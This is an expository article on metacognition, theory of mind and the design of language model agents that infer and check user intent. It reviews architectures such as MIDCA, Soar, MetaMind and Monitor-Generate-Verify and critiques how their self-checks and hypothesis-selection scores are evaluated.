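# Metacognitive Architectures in Language Model Agents and the Checking of Inferred User Intent

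## Background: metacognition, theory of mind and user intent

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using what one notices to steer it. Psychologists named it in the 1970s, and programmers built computer systems on the idea well before language models existed. Some developers now build language model agents that form a hypothesis about what a user means, test either the hypothesis or the reply based on it, and revise whichever fails. Whether these tests, or intent checks, bring agents closer to what users want depends mostly on what the hypothesis or reply is compared with.

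### Agents and the requests they receive

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. *Phronix* (2026) describes it as "stateless and stochastic" because it samples every answer afresh and retains only what the caller puts back into the prompt. An agent is a model run in a loop by a surrounding program, the harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model emits text in a fixed format that names an action, or "tool", such as a web search. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Some harnesses also let the model store notes that last from one run to the next. An agent's information about a particular user is therefore either in the current prompt or in a stored record that the harness may or may not fetch. A stored record of the user's goals, preferences and states is called a user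 model.

Suppose the user says "It's cold in here." *MetaMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent that infers unspoken intent, lists three things this could be: an observation, a polite request to close a window, or an expression of discomfort that looks for sympathy. The meaning depends on who says it, to whom and where. An agent that answers "Yes, it is 17 degrees" has responded to the literal words but may have missed the intent, a failing that *AURA* (2026) describes as common. A request is underspecified when it fits several outcomes the user might want, and this one fits at least three.

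People underspecify plain requests as well as hints. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They kept the conversations in which the researcher reworded the question after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and last wordings, the last added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first wordings, 45% left out a limit of time, place, population or field, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. Because the study kept only conversations with reworded questions, the 176 in 203 is weak evidence of how many requests overall leave something out. The breakdown of what was missing is more useful, as is the finding that these users could supply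 the missing information once an answer had revealed the gap.

The gap can be invisible to the agent. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, whose wording has competing readings, from requests that pose a clear problem but omit facts needed to solve it. It calls only the second kind "underspecified", while the wider sense used above covers both. Competing readings are present in the text, but a missing fact leaves no trace there, so a model can assume a value and answer with full confidence. Agents are still expected to handle such requests. *Further Details*, the methodology page of the AI Agent Index, a 2025 survey of 30 agentic systems, includes "handling under-specified instructions" among the marks of an agent.

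### Two accounts of metacognition

The developmental psychologist John Flavell, who coined "metacognition" by analogy with "metalanguage", described it in 1979 as having four interacting parts. Metacognitive knowledge is what a person believes about themselves as a thinker, about kinds of task, and about which strategies work. Metacognitive experiences are feelings that arise during a task, such as a sense that the material is too hard or that an answer is inconsistent. The other two parts are the person's goals and the actions, or strategies, they use to reach them.

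Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, restated the account as an algorithm. The person first recalls knowledge relevant to the goal and task. They then sense how difficult the task is, interpret that feeling using that knowledge, and pick a strategy. The result produces new feelings about how well things went, which prompt a choice of check. The person checks plausibility if they doubt the result is valid, or coherence if they sense that something is missing. They then update their knowledge based on what happened and repeat the cycle until they reach the goal.

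A man's friend tells him she has been offered a job in another city. He congratulates her and starts asking about flats. Her answers are short, and he feels that something is off (a metacognitive experience). He knows that he tends to jump to practicalities, that job news is often mixed news, and that asking usually works better than guessing (knowledge of self, task and strategy). His goal is to help her, so he stops and says, "I assumed you were pleased. Are you?" Her answer may change what he believes about his own habits.

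Oh and Gobet point out that Flavell's account has no working memory. It does not specify where a feeling of difficulty is held while a strategy runs, or how a person keeps track of feelings and results across cycles. If the man misreads his friend three times in one evening, the model has no mechanism for counting the failures and getting him to stop guessing.

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) start from the case of a student preparing for an exam and divide thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a word. The meta-level holds a running model of the object-level, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring sends information up to the meta-level and changes its model. Control sends information down and starts, continues or stops an activity at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone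 handset and control to speaking into it.

Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as logically separate from control because control by itself yields no information, just as speaking into a telephone tells the speaker nothing about the other end. A system with control alone therefore gets no feedback. They liken monitoring without control to the position of a spy, or of a time traveller who can watch history but not change it.

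The same framework applies to the man and his friend. Working out what she means and choosing what to say next are object-level activities. He is monitoring when he notices that his interpretation does not fit her short answers, and he exercises control when he decides to drop the subject of flats and ask her. If he had noticed the short answers but kept talking about rents, he would have had monitoring without control. The reverse would be a man who asks "Are you pleased?" every five minutes, whatever his friend says.

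The student's study routine is the same kind of loop. The student sets a standard of mastery for each item, judges how well it has been learned, and keeps studying until the judgement reaches the standard. The routine therefore depends on the judgement being accurate. In one experiment, researchers told college students to study each item until they were sure of being 100% correct on a coming recall test. The students recalled 49%. Each item got only one self-paced study trial, so repeated study might produce better results. The chapter suggests that such errors arise partly because people judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, which is a poor guide to recalling it later.

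Nelson and Narens argued that a system can use an imperfect view of itself to change its own behaviour, and that researchers should therefore measure both the accuracy and the distortions of that view. In the case of the 49%, the students' loop ran as described, but monitoring produced a wrong signal and control acted on it by ending study. An agent that redrafts a reply until its own score passes a threshold can fail in the same way.

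### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and use these to predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in a paper on chimpanzees. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them allows predictions. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach. After each showing, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem in which the man first had to unload heavy blocks from a box.

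Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah understood the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They conceded that this experiment could not confirm it, because she might have been completing sequences familiar from her own life, or putting herself in his place and choosing what she would do. They also asked only whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states at all, and left for later the question of whether its attributions are accurate. An agent that acts on a user's behalf cannot postpone the question of accuracy in the same way.

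Metacognition concerns one's own thinking, and theory of mind mainly concerns other people's, though Premack and Woodruff's definition of theory of mind also covers mental states that an individual attributes to himself. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that mindreading comes first, and that people come to know their own minds by applying the same ability to themselves. On this view, uncertainty is metacognitive only when it takes the form of a judgement about one's own mind. Proust (2025), in the encyclopedia article *Metacognition*, calls this position monist and contrasts it with a dualist view, on which feelings such as the sense of knowing can guide behaviour without such a judgement. The evidence for the dualist view comes from animals and young children that do not read minds. Monkeys can monitor their own memory. Children of 20 months turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot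 remember where a toy is, although on the traditional view mindreading does not emerge until about age five. Monists reply that simple learning from rewards explains all these results. Dualists respond by citing recordings of animals' brain activity that tracked confidence and was unrelated to recent rewards. Together, the findings from infants and the brain recordings make it hard to hold that all monitoring depends on mindreading, although explicit, reportable judgements about oneself may still do so.

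However metacognition and theory of mind are related in humans, an agent needs both to question its interpretation of a user. Theory of mind lets it infer from a user's remark that she is cold and wants the window shut. Metacognition lets it judge that this is one of several possible interpretations and that it rests on four words. Neither ability, however strong, can establish what she wants.

### Actual intent, inferred intent and three comparisons

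Actual intent is what the user wants, whether or not they said it. Inferred intent is the system's hypothesis about what the user wants, which the system acts on. The user's stated request may differ from both.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use a formal definition of how a stated goal and an actual one come apart. Treat a goal as a set of facts that should hold at the end. Let $G^H$ be the goal the human specified and $G^*$ the true goal, including whatever the human assumed went without saying. Let $s_\pi$ be the state that results when the agent carries out a sequence of actions $\pi$ from its real starting point. The stated goal is misaligned with the true one if there is some $\pi$ for which

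$$G^H \subseteq s_\pi \quad \text{but} \quad G^* \not\subseteq s_\pi .$$

In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's checking account, which empties it and triggers overdraft fees. The rent is paid, so every fact in $G^H$ holds, but the outcome harms the customer. Under the definition, one possible bad sequence is enough to make the goal misaligned, even if the agent chooses a better one.

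A user's actual intent can also change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) models intent as a task with a set of details, only some of which the user has revealed. A user looking for a restaurant in New York may add that she is vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, or ask to book a table. Adding a detail gives the agent more information about the same intent, but changing the location can make a previously correct hypothesis wrong. In scripted conversations with six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. These conversations were also longer than the original one-message problems, which may account for part of the loss.

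With these terms in place, an agent, or a researcher studying one, can make three different comparisons:

1. The reply with the inferred intent. A model can do this alone. When it judges its own work and nothing new comes in from the user, the comparison is a self-check. The last stage of the system that Zhang and colleagues built is of this kind.
2. The inferred intent with evidence from the user, such as the next message, an answer to a question, or a correction.
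3. The reply with the user's own verdict on whether it was what they wanted.

A reply can fit the intent an agent has inferred without meeting the user's actual intent. Suppose a retired man types "It's cold in here" to an agent that controls his heating. The agent infers that he wants the room warmer, so it raises the thermostat from 17 to 22 degrees and kindly tells him he should feel the difference within half an hour. Judged against the inferred intent, the reply is close to perfect, and the room does warm up. But the man had deliberately set the thermostat to 17 degrees because he is worried about his gas bill, which the agent has now increased. He was hoping for cheap ways to keep warm.

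Evidence from the user could have exposed the mistake, such as the setting he had chosen himself or a next message asking what this was going to cost. A second pass over the reply might have improved the wording or picked a gentler 21 degrees, which would have raised the score but not helped him. If an agent's hypotheses are right six times in ten, roughly four users in ten will get an answer to something else even when every reply matches its hypothesis perfectly, except where a wrong hypothesis happens to lead to a useful reply.

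Wen and colleagues measured something similar with a different check. They removed details from research questions, let agents answer the trimmed versions, and had a judge model (a language model that scores another's output) grade each answer against the full question. The answers covered less of the full question, but the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them did not change significantly, so checking the citations would not have revealed the drop in coverage.

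Comparisons that involve the user also have weaknesses. "OK, thanks" could mean that the man is content or that he has given up. The user's verdict comes only after the agent has acted, which for a research report can mean after the user has read many pages. Verdicts are also expensive to collect, so experimenters often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and has access to a hidden goal. Sikes and Sreedharan used one to answer their agents' questions because experiments with people would have cost too much.

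## How theories of metacognition became agent designs

Programs that monitor and control their own reasoning existed before language models. Most are cognitive architectures, which provide the fixed components of a mind (memory, a way of choosing actions, a way of learning). A programmer then adds knowledge for each task. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) found 36 architectures that record their own reasoning and use the record later. They complain that many designers borrowed directly from human psychology instead of building on earlier architectures, so they kept reinventing the same ideas.

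### Impasses and failed expectations

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, chooses an operator, or possible next step, on each cycle. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes what happens when it cannot choose. Soar treats a tie, a conflict or a missing option as an impasse and records which type it is. It then opens a substate, a smaller problem with its own round of choices, and passes the result back to the parent problem. A learning process called chunking turns the solution, and the conditions it depended on, into a new rule. The next time those conditions hold, the rule applies and there is no impasse.

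Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, give the example of a chess program that has run out of memorised opening moves. No single move stands out, so the program opens a substate, tries the candidates on internal copies of the board, compares the results and picks one.

An impasse indicates indecision rather than error. If an agent is sure that "It's cold in here" means "turn up the heating", it clearly prefers one interpretation and never reaches a substate, even if that interpretation is wrong.

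Meta-AQUA, CARINA and MIDCA react to failed expectations instead. Each records a trace of its reasoning and looks for places where the reasoning went wrong. MIDCA's method of explaining failures follows the work on Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program from the 1990s.

MIDCA (the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture) has two loops. The lower one perceives the world, interprets it, checks whether goals are met, commits to a goal, plans and acts. After each of these phases the upper loop runs a full cycle of its own, in which the lower loop takes the place of the outside world. According to Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, the trace alternates between mental actions, such as planning, and snapshots of memory. Each snapshot has seven entries: the current goal, the list of pending goals, the plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies,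 any explanations and the last action taken. A metacognitive expectation is a triple

$$(s_i,\ \alpha_i,\ s_{i+1}),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is a mental action and the two $s$ terms specify what memory should hold before and after it. For planning, memory should hold a goal before and a plan after.

Cox and colleagues describe a gardening agent that has to remove invasive plants and protect native ones. Its model of spraying herbicide omits that the spray also kills plants nearby. When the agent sprays an invader, the native plant next to it dies. The lower loop treats this as an ordinary surprise and tries to explain it, but fails because the model lacks the spray's effect on neighbouring plants.

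The upper loop now inspects the trace and finds that an expected explanation is missing: the agent detected a discrepancy and tried to explain it, but produced no explanation. The upper loop retrieves a case from a library of explanations of reasoning failures, checks that the case's preconditions hold, and uses it to identify a cause, here a gap in the agent's knowledge. It then sets a goal of learning the missing fact and plans the learning steps. After that, the lower loop can plan its spraying with a better model. In other situations, the upper loop can switch reasoning methods or change the agent's goals, for instance to an easier one that serves the same end.

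Cox and colleagues add in a footnote that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it would have had an explanation, and no metacognitive expectation would have failed. The expectation is therefore met whenever the agent has an explanation, even a wrong one. If the other gardener had sprayed but missed the plant, the agent would still have blamed him, and the upper loop would have found nothing to correct.

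MIDCA's upper, metacognitive loop took years to build. *Anticipatory Thinking* (2019) reports that most work until then had gone into the lower loop, although the upper one could already switch planning algorithms during a run. Cox and colleagues describe their 2021 version of MIDCA as the first with the whole metacognitive loop implemented.

### Metacognition without a separate level

MIDCA follows Nelson and Narens in giving the meta-level its own mechanisms. Laird and colleagues think separate mechanisms are unnecessary. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract summary of what architectures such as Soar have in common. In their proposal, an agent reasons about itself with the same memory and rules that it uses for everything else.

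They would make three additions. Each module would post its status in working memory, for instance that a retrieval failed or that the retrieved word is uncommon. The agent would keep a memory of past episodes. It could also represent imagined situations, marked so that it cannot confuse them with the real one.

One of their examples is a robot that stores leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls what it did, notices that it kept returning to the same state, and learns to leave the door open while items remain. The robot's own processing had not failed, so the monitoring started only because a person complained.

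The proposal includes worked examples but no experiment. It arguably resembles a language model agent more closely than MIDCA does, because it restricts reasoning to the contents of working memory, much as a language model works from its prompt.

### Building an upper level around a language model

A language model has no built-in trace, substates or status buffers, so a designer has to add them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a model plus its harness. Designers therefore usually have to control the model's next step through the harness, unless they leave that control to the model's own text or train it into the model.

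The simplest way to add an upper level is with a prompt. *Think²* (2026) turns the psychologist Ann Brown's phases of planning, monitoring and evaluation into instructions for the model. The results with Llama-3-8B, a small model, were mixed. On CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting what code outputs, it scored 5.12% with these instructions, against 25.62% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. On CorrectBench, where the model has to diagnose errors, it scored 68.14%, against 52.91% with standard prompting. *Think²* attributes the losses to the complexity of the prompt. These results suggest that such a prompt helps mostly when the task itself is to find mistakes.

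Other designers give the monitoring to a separate component. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a system for search agents in which a fast monitor compares the agent's reasoning with the outside evidence the agent has retrieved. If the two disagree, a slower monitor consults records of earlier experience and generates a corrective action. This resembles MIDCA's sequence of detecting a discrepancy and then responding to it.

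A third option is an explicit model of the system. One method in the survey uses a language model's internal signals to sort its knowledge into mastered, confused and missing areas, then adds knowledge where needed. Training can also build monitoring into the model. Another group fine-tuned reasoning models to predict their pass rate and solution length before producing a solution. Liu and colleagues note that training methods are still limited and that much of the work relies on prompting.

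### Monitor-Generate-Verify

Oh and Gobet's restatement of Flavell is also a criticism of how language models usually check their work. In a generate-then-verify system, the model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. Oh and Gobet argue that such systems omit the step that should come first, in which a person judges how hard the task is and which approach suits it. They cite Luo and colleagues (2025), who found that models that start with a poor line of reasoning lose nearly 20% in accuracy and seldom recover, a pattern known as the prefix dominance trap. This finding shows how much a bad start reduces accuracy, but not that monitoring beforehand would prevent one, and Oh and Gobet say only that the omission "may contribute".

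The Monitor-Generate-Verify framework groups the steps of Flavell's account into three phases. In the monitor phase, the system recalls relevant knowledge and judges how difficult the task is. In the generate phase, it picks a strategy and carries it out. In the verify phase, it checks the result and updates its knowledge. From the second cycle on, it also considers how the last attempt went when judging difficulty.

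Oh and Gobet also formalise Nelson and Narens's account of searching memory. One counter accumulates evidence that the answer is in memory and another that it is not. If there is too little evidence either way, the system searches harder. If the positive evidence is ahead it continues, and if the negative is ahead it stops. It gives an answer once its confidence passes a threshold $\lambda$, which falls as the search drags on:

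$$\lambda^{(\tau+1)} = \lambda^{(0)}\, e^{-\alpha\,(\tau + f_\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ counts cycles, $f_\tau$ counts failed attempts and $\alpha$ sets the rate of decline. An answer that was not good enough on the first cycle can therefore pass on the fifth. This is a sensible way to end a search of one's own memory, but in an agent that is guessing what a user means, it would let a weak guess through because the agent had already spent a long time on it. The exponential form is Oh and Gobet's own reading, since the original theory does not specify one.

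Their paper offers no empirical validation. Oh (2025) tested the Flavell version separately in *Before you ‹think›, monitor*, implementing it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and running it on 659 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test set. Oh's is the only implementation of the framework that Liu and colleagues name in their July 2026 survey.

In Oh's program, the model first rates the problem's difficulty $d$ from 0 to 1 without solving it. It then picks one of 20 strategies and solves the problem using up to $400 + 400d$ tokens and a sampling temperature of $0.3 + 0.2d$, so solutions to harder problems can be longer and more varied. Finally, it scores its solution for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. The program stops if the mean score is at least 0.85, or after three cycles. Oh compared it with Self-Verification, which generates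 three solutions and tests each by working backwards, and with Self-Refine, which alternates criticism and revision.

| Method | Correct of 659 | Accuracy | Seconds per problem | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Verification | 442 | 67.07% | 7.52 | 1.2 |
| Self-Refine | 451 | 68.44% | 6.98 | 2.0 |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify | 497 | 75.42% | 9.60 | 1.3 |

A lead of 46 problems would rarely arise by chance in a sample this size, although Oh ran each method only once. It is much less clear that monitoring produced the lead. The 20 strategies came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 labelled GSM8K problems with the skills they require, and Oh's description of the two rival methods includes no such list. Strategies drawn from a stronger model's work on the same kind of problem could account for some or all of the gain. An ablation that kept the strategies and removed the difficulty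 rating would have helped to separate their effect from that of monitoring. The comparison also does not include the base model alone.

When checking its own work, the model must have given passing scores to dozens of the program's 162 wrong answers. If all 162 had scored below 0.85, each would have used three cycles, and the mean number of attempts would have been at least 1.49. The actual mean was 1.3. Oh acknowledges that self-verification is "fundamentally unreliable" and suggests a much larger model or an external checker for that phase.

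The program also implements only part of the theory. Its stored knowledge is mainly about strategies, with little about the model's own abilities or about kinds of task, and the program doesn't update that knowledge after working on a problem. It applies the same four scores every time, whereas in Flavell's account a person chooses a check that fits the doubt. Arithmetic problems include everything the solver needs, so the result doesn't show how the program would handle requests that leave something out.

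### Control paths and reflective paragraphs

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a benchmark for language models based on the work of Nelson and Narens, distinguishes monitoring without control, control without monitoring, and the coupling of the two.

Fan and Lan offer a finer scale for designs. The lowest level is a label such as "reflection" with no mechanism behind it. The second is a function that the program can call, and the third is an explicit stored state. At the fourth level, a trigger carries out the control step automatically. At the highest level, experience changes how the system exercises control in future. Saving a written reflection counts only if it has that effect.

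By this standard, a prompt that asks for a monitoring paragraph ranks near the bottom. The paragraph can influence the rest of the answer, since the model conditions on everything written so far, but the answer does not have to change when the paragraph reports a problem. Oh's program probably belongs at the fourth level, because its code uses the difficulty rating to set the budget and runs another cycle when the score is low. Fan and Lan also put KnowNo, a system in which uncertainty triggers a request for help, at the fourth level.

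Many of the specialised language model systems that Fan and Lan reviewed receive the top rating for at least one mechanism, such as learning from results which memories to keep. The closest counterparts to MIDCA include ADAS and AFlow, which use feedback from evaluations to search for better agent designs or workflows, but only make these changes between trials. Fan and Lan found no system that can replace its active planner or stopping rule mid-run in response to a diagnosis, which is the purpose of MIDCA's upper loop. Oh's program, which they did not review, does part of this because it can switch strategies after a failed check, though only within a fixed list and a fixed loop. A single coder assigned Fan and Lan's ratings, which are provisional. They also looked for the deepest example of each mechanism and excluded systems that expose none, so the typical "metacognitive" agent is probably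 shallower than their results suggest.

Liu and colleagues similarly complain that authors often use the word "metacognition" for plain reflection and revision, which matches its meaning in psychology only loosely, and that definitions conflict. One group uses it to mean the ability to evaluate one's competence from internal representations, while another uses it to mean a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Such complaints predate language models. Nolte and colleagues quote Ann Brown, who in 1987 described metacognition research as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

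Liu and colleagues also present the defence that metacognition can be functional, so a system need not be conscious or introspect as people do if it does the same job. This is a good answer to the objection that a program has no feelings of difficulty, but it is a much weaker defence of the reflective paragraph, because the job includes control. Nolte and colleagues also use a functional definition, but a demanding one, under which a system is metacognitive if it uses a model of itself in its interaction with itself. A program that rereads a draft and fixes the wording has a representation of the draft, which is not the same as a model of its own reasoning.

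A design can meet that definition and still serve the wrong goal. Suppose the agent that turned up the retired man's heating had MIDCA's complete upper loop. Its goal is a warmer room, its planner produces a plan, and the plan works. No expectation fails at either level, so the upper loop has nothing to diagnose, even though the man's gas bill goes up. To catch the mistake, the agent would need to expect something about him, such as that he will be glad of the change, and have some evidence from him to compare with that expectation.

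## Forming and choosing hypotheses about what the user means

An agent needs at least one interpretation of the man in the cold room, and preferably several, before it can test any. Zhang and colleagues' MetaMind system splits this work between two agents, each a set of prompts to a language model. The first writes hypotheses about the user's state of mind. The second rewrites them to fit social norms and passes a single hypothesis to a third agent, which drafts the reply and checks it.

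### Writing the hypotheses

The Theory-of-Mind Agent receives the user's latest utterance, the conversation so far, and a memory of the user's preferences and emotional habits. It first prompts the model for three to five commonsense interpretations of the user's unstated needs. It then has the model compare an interpretation with the memory and score the match from 1 to 5, lowering the score if anything in the memory contradicts the interpretation. Next, the model labels the mental state involved as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought. Finally, the agent writes $k$ hypotheses, each with a type, a two-sentence description and the words or memories that support it. The prompt specifies that the hypotheses should be varied and include both surface readings and deeper psychological ones.

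Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who remarks that "work has been exhausting lately". The agent may infer burnout, frustration or a need for empathy, and a tired user may well have all of these. Because several hypotheses can be true at once, their probabilities can add up to more than one. When MetaMind later selects a hypothesis, it is partly choosing which of several true ones to act on.

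In one of the published conversations, the assistant tries to persuade a tired friend to go running in the mornings, and the friend answers that there is no time. The agent writes three hypotheses: that the friend doubts their own discipline, that they want a routine that is easy to start, and that they feel overwhelmed by their schedule. In another conversation, two analysts competing for a promotion trade insults before a pitch, and the agent writes only one hypothesis, that the user wants to shake the assistant's confidence. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent missed larger goals, such as protecting one's image as a leader. A selection rule cannot fix this kind of failure, since it can only choose among the hypotheses the agent has written. Although the experiments set $k$ to six, the published conversations show between one and four hypotheses at a time, perhaps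 because they are abridged.

### The selection score

The agent that rewrites and selects is the "Moral Agent" in the conference version of the paper and the "Domain Agent" in another. Write $c$ for everything it has to go on: the utterance, the conversation and the memory. Once it has rewritten the hypotheses, it gives each one the score

$$s(h) = \lambda\,P(h\mid c) + (1-\lambda)\,\log\frac{P(h\mid c)}{P(h)}$$

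and keeps the highest. The first term is the probability of the hypothesis given the context. The second, the information gain, measures how far the context has raised that probability above $P(h)$, its value with no context at all. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 0.6.

Suppose one hypothesis about the man in the cold room is that he would like more heat, with a probability of 0.9 in context and 0.5 without it. Another is that he is trying to save money, with 0.5 in context and 0.1 without. The scores are

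$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times \ln(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.78$$

for more heat and

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times \ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.94$$

for saving money. The less probable reading wins, and it would keep winning until $\lambda$ rose above about 0.72.

Information gain keeps the agent from favoring hypotheses that are probable but uninformative. "The user wants a helpful answer" is true of nearly everyone, so the agent learns nothing from it, yet ranking by probability alone would put it first. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, it scores 0.60, below both readings of the man. In this example, the highest-scoring reading also happens to match what the man cares about.

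The problem appears when readings exclude each other. Suppose the man either wants the agent to do something (probability 0.7 in context, 0.6 without it) or is only making conversation (0.3 and 0.1). The first reading scores 0.48 and the second 0.62, so MetaMind would act on a reading to which it assigns a probability of only 30%. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio $P(h\mid c)/P(h)$ equals $P(c\mid h)/P(c)$, and $P(c)$ is the same for every hypothesis. The information gain therefore ranks hypotheses by how well they would explain what the user said, however rare they are. A doctor who reasoned this way would too often diagnose a rare disease that fits the symptoms perfectly instead of a common one that fits them fairly well.

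### Where the probabilities come from

MetaMind has two ways to obtain $P$. Some models expose the probability they assign to each token, or word fragment. With these, the program puts the context in the prompt, reads off the probability of each successive token of the hypothesis, and multiplies them. It gets $P(h)$ the same way with the context left blank. With other models, it asks for a rating of "high", "mid" or "low" for how likely the hypothesis is to be correct, and converts the word to a number. Zhang and colleagues give 0.9 as the value for "high". If "mid" is 0.5 and "low" is 0.1, these are all the scores a hypothesis can get:

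| Rating in context | "High" without context | "Mid" without context | "Low" without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.54 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| Mid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Low | −0.82 | −0.58 | 0.06 |

A "mid" reading that started "low" ranks above a "high" reading that started at any other value. With so few possible values, ties among six hypotheses are also likely.

Token probabilities cause a different problem. If a 30-token hypothesis has an average probability per token of 0.5 in context and 0.4 without it, the probability of the whole text in context is $0.5^{30}$, or about one in a billion. The first term, which is meant to balance plausibility against informativeness, therefore adds almost nothing to the score. Each score is effectively $(1-\lambda)$ times the information gain, and since that factor is the same for every hypothesis, $\lambda$ no longer affects which one is chosen.

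Length now affects the score instead. The 30-token hypothesis scores 2.68, while one of 10 tokens with the same averages scores 0.89. The published algorithm also adds a small constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. If that constant is $10^{-8}$, the longer hypothesis falls to 0.04 and the shorter one scores higher. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the choice can depend on details that have nothing to do with the user. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove much of the effect.

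The rating prompt has the model judge whether a hypothesis is correct, while the product of token probabilities measures how likely the model is to continue the prompt with exactly those words. "She wants the window shut" and "she would like the window closed" can therefore get different values under the second method, even though they make the same claim. In both methods all the numbers come from the model, so the selection is a self-check.

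### Tuning on the test

Zhang and colleagues chose the settings by a search on ToMBench, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about people's mental states. They tried every combination of 11 values of $k$, 101 values of $\lambda$ and 101 values of a weight in the reply check, or 112,211 combinations in all, with GPT-4 as the base model. The best accuracy for each number of hypotheses was:

| Hypotheses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
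|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.503 | 0.587 | 0.672 | 0.756 | 0.822 | 0.755 | 0.672 | 0.587 | 0.503 |

They then evaluated the system on ToMBench, where it scored 81.0% with settings close to the best ones, against 74.8% for GPT-4 alone. Choosing settings on the same questions that later measure success inflates the result. They count 1,079 questions in the test, and with that many, chance alone moves a score by about 1.2 points either way. Choosing the best of so many combinations could therefore plausibly account for some of the 6.2-point gain, though probably not all of it.

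The system's dependence on $k$, the number of hypotheses, is more worrying. It beats GPT-4 by itself only when $k$ is five, six or seven. Its score falls to 67.2% with eight hypotheses and 50.3% with ten. Someone building an agent for real users has no answer key to tune $k$ against, and the best value for short test questions may be wrong for a long conversation about a heating bill.

The table's result for zero hypotheses is also hard to explain. With no hypotheses, the system should do roughly what GPT-4 does by itself, yet it loses more than 30 points. In a separate ablation on ToMBench's social tasks, removing the structured generation of hypotheses lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points. The accuracies in the table are also almost perfectly symmetrical around six hypotheses. The results for five and seven are within 0.001 of each other, and those for four and eight, three and nine, and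 two and ten are identical. Measured accuracies are seldom this symmetrical, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the pattern. The table is therefore poor evidence that six is the best number or that adding more hypotheses lowers accuracy.

ToMBench has one advantage over a self-check: its answer key is independent of the model. But it covers several kinds of mental state, and GPT-4 did no better inside MetaMind on questions about intentions, the kind closest to what a user wants. It scored 84.7% alone and 84.3% inside MetaMind. The largest gain, 16.1 points, was on questions about what people know.

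### When a norm changes a fact

Before the hypotheses are scored, the second agent revises them using cultural, ethical and role-based rules. One rule is "Romantic suggestions are not appropriate in professional settings", so if the Theory-of-Mind Agent infers a romantic intention in a professional conversation, the second agent reinterprets it, for instance as a joke or a misunderstanding.

People sometimes make romantic suggestions at work even when a rule says they shouldn't, so the rule doesn't settle whether a particular user is making one. Suppose an employee tells the office's AI assistant that it is the only one who understands him and asks it to dinner. If he means it, an agent that recognises this can decline kindly and clearly, while one that has reclassified the invitation as a joke may joke back. Even someone who cares only about the rule should want the agent to recognise when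 a user breaks it.

The order of the steps makes this worse. The agent scores only the rewritten hypotheses, so it cannot select an original, however well that original fits the evidence. The rewriting prompt includes instructions to log changes and note remaining risks, but the reply stage receives only the selected hypothesis, the memory and the user's words.

The best defence is that norms are evidence of what a person means, because most people follow them most of the time. Suppose the employee would be twice as likely to use these words if he were sincere as if he were joking, but jokes of this kind outnumber sincere invitations nine to one in that office. The odds that he is sincere are then two to nine, a probability of about 18%, so "It was a joke" is the better guess.

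This justifies lowering the probability to 18%, but not deleting the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues say that a rule can reweight a hypothesis, but their procedure rewrites every hypothesis. The scoring step already conditions on the conversation, including its setting, so also rewriting a hypothesis because of the setting risks counting the setting twice.

A further defence is that some mistakes are worse than others. Treating a colleague's joke as an advance embarrasses everyone, so it may be wise to act as though it were a joke even when that is uncertain. That is a sound reason to choose a careful reply, and the agent can do so while still believing there is an 18% chance that the colleague is sincere. But if the agent also lets that reason shape its hypothesis, it can't later distinguish what it thought likely from what it thought proper.

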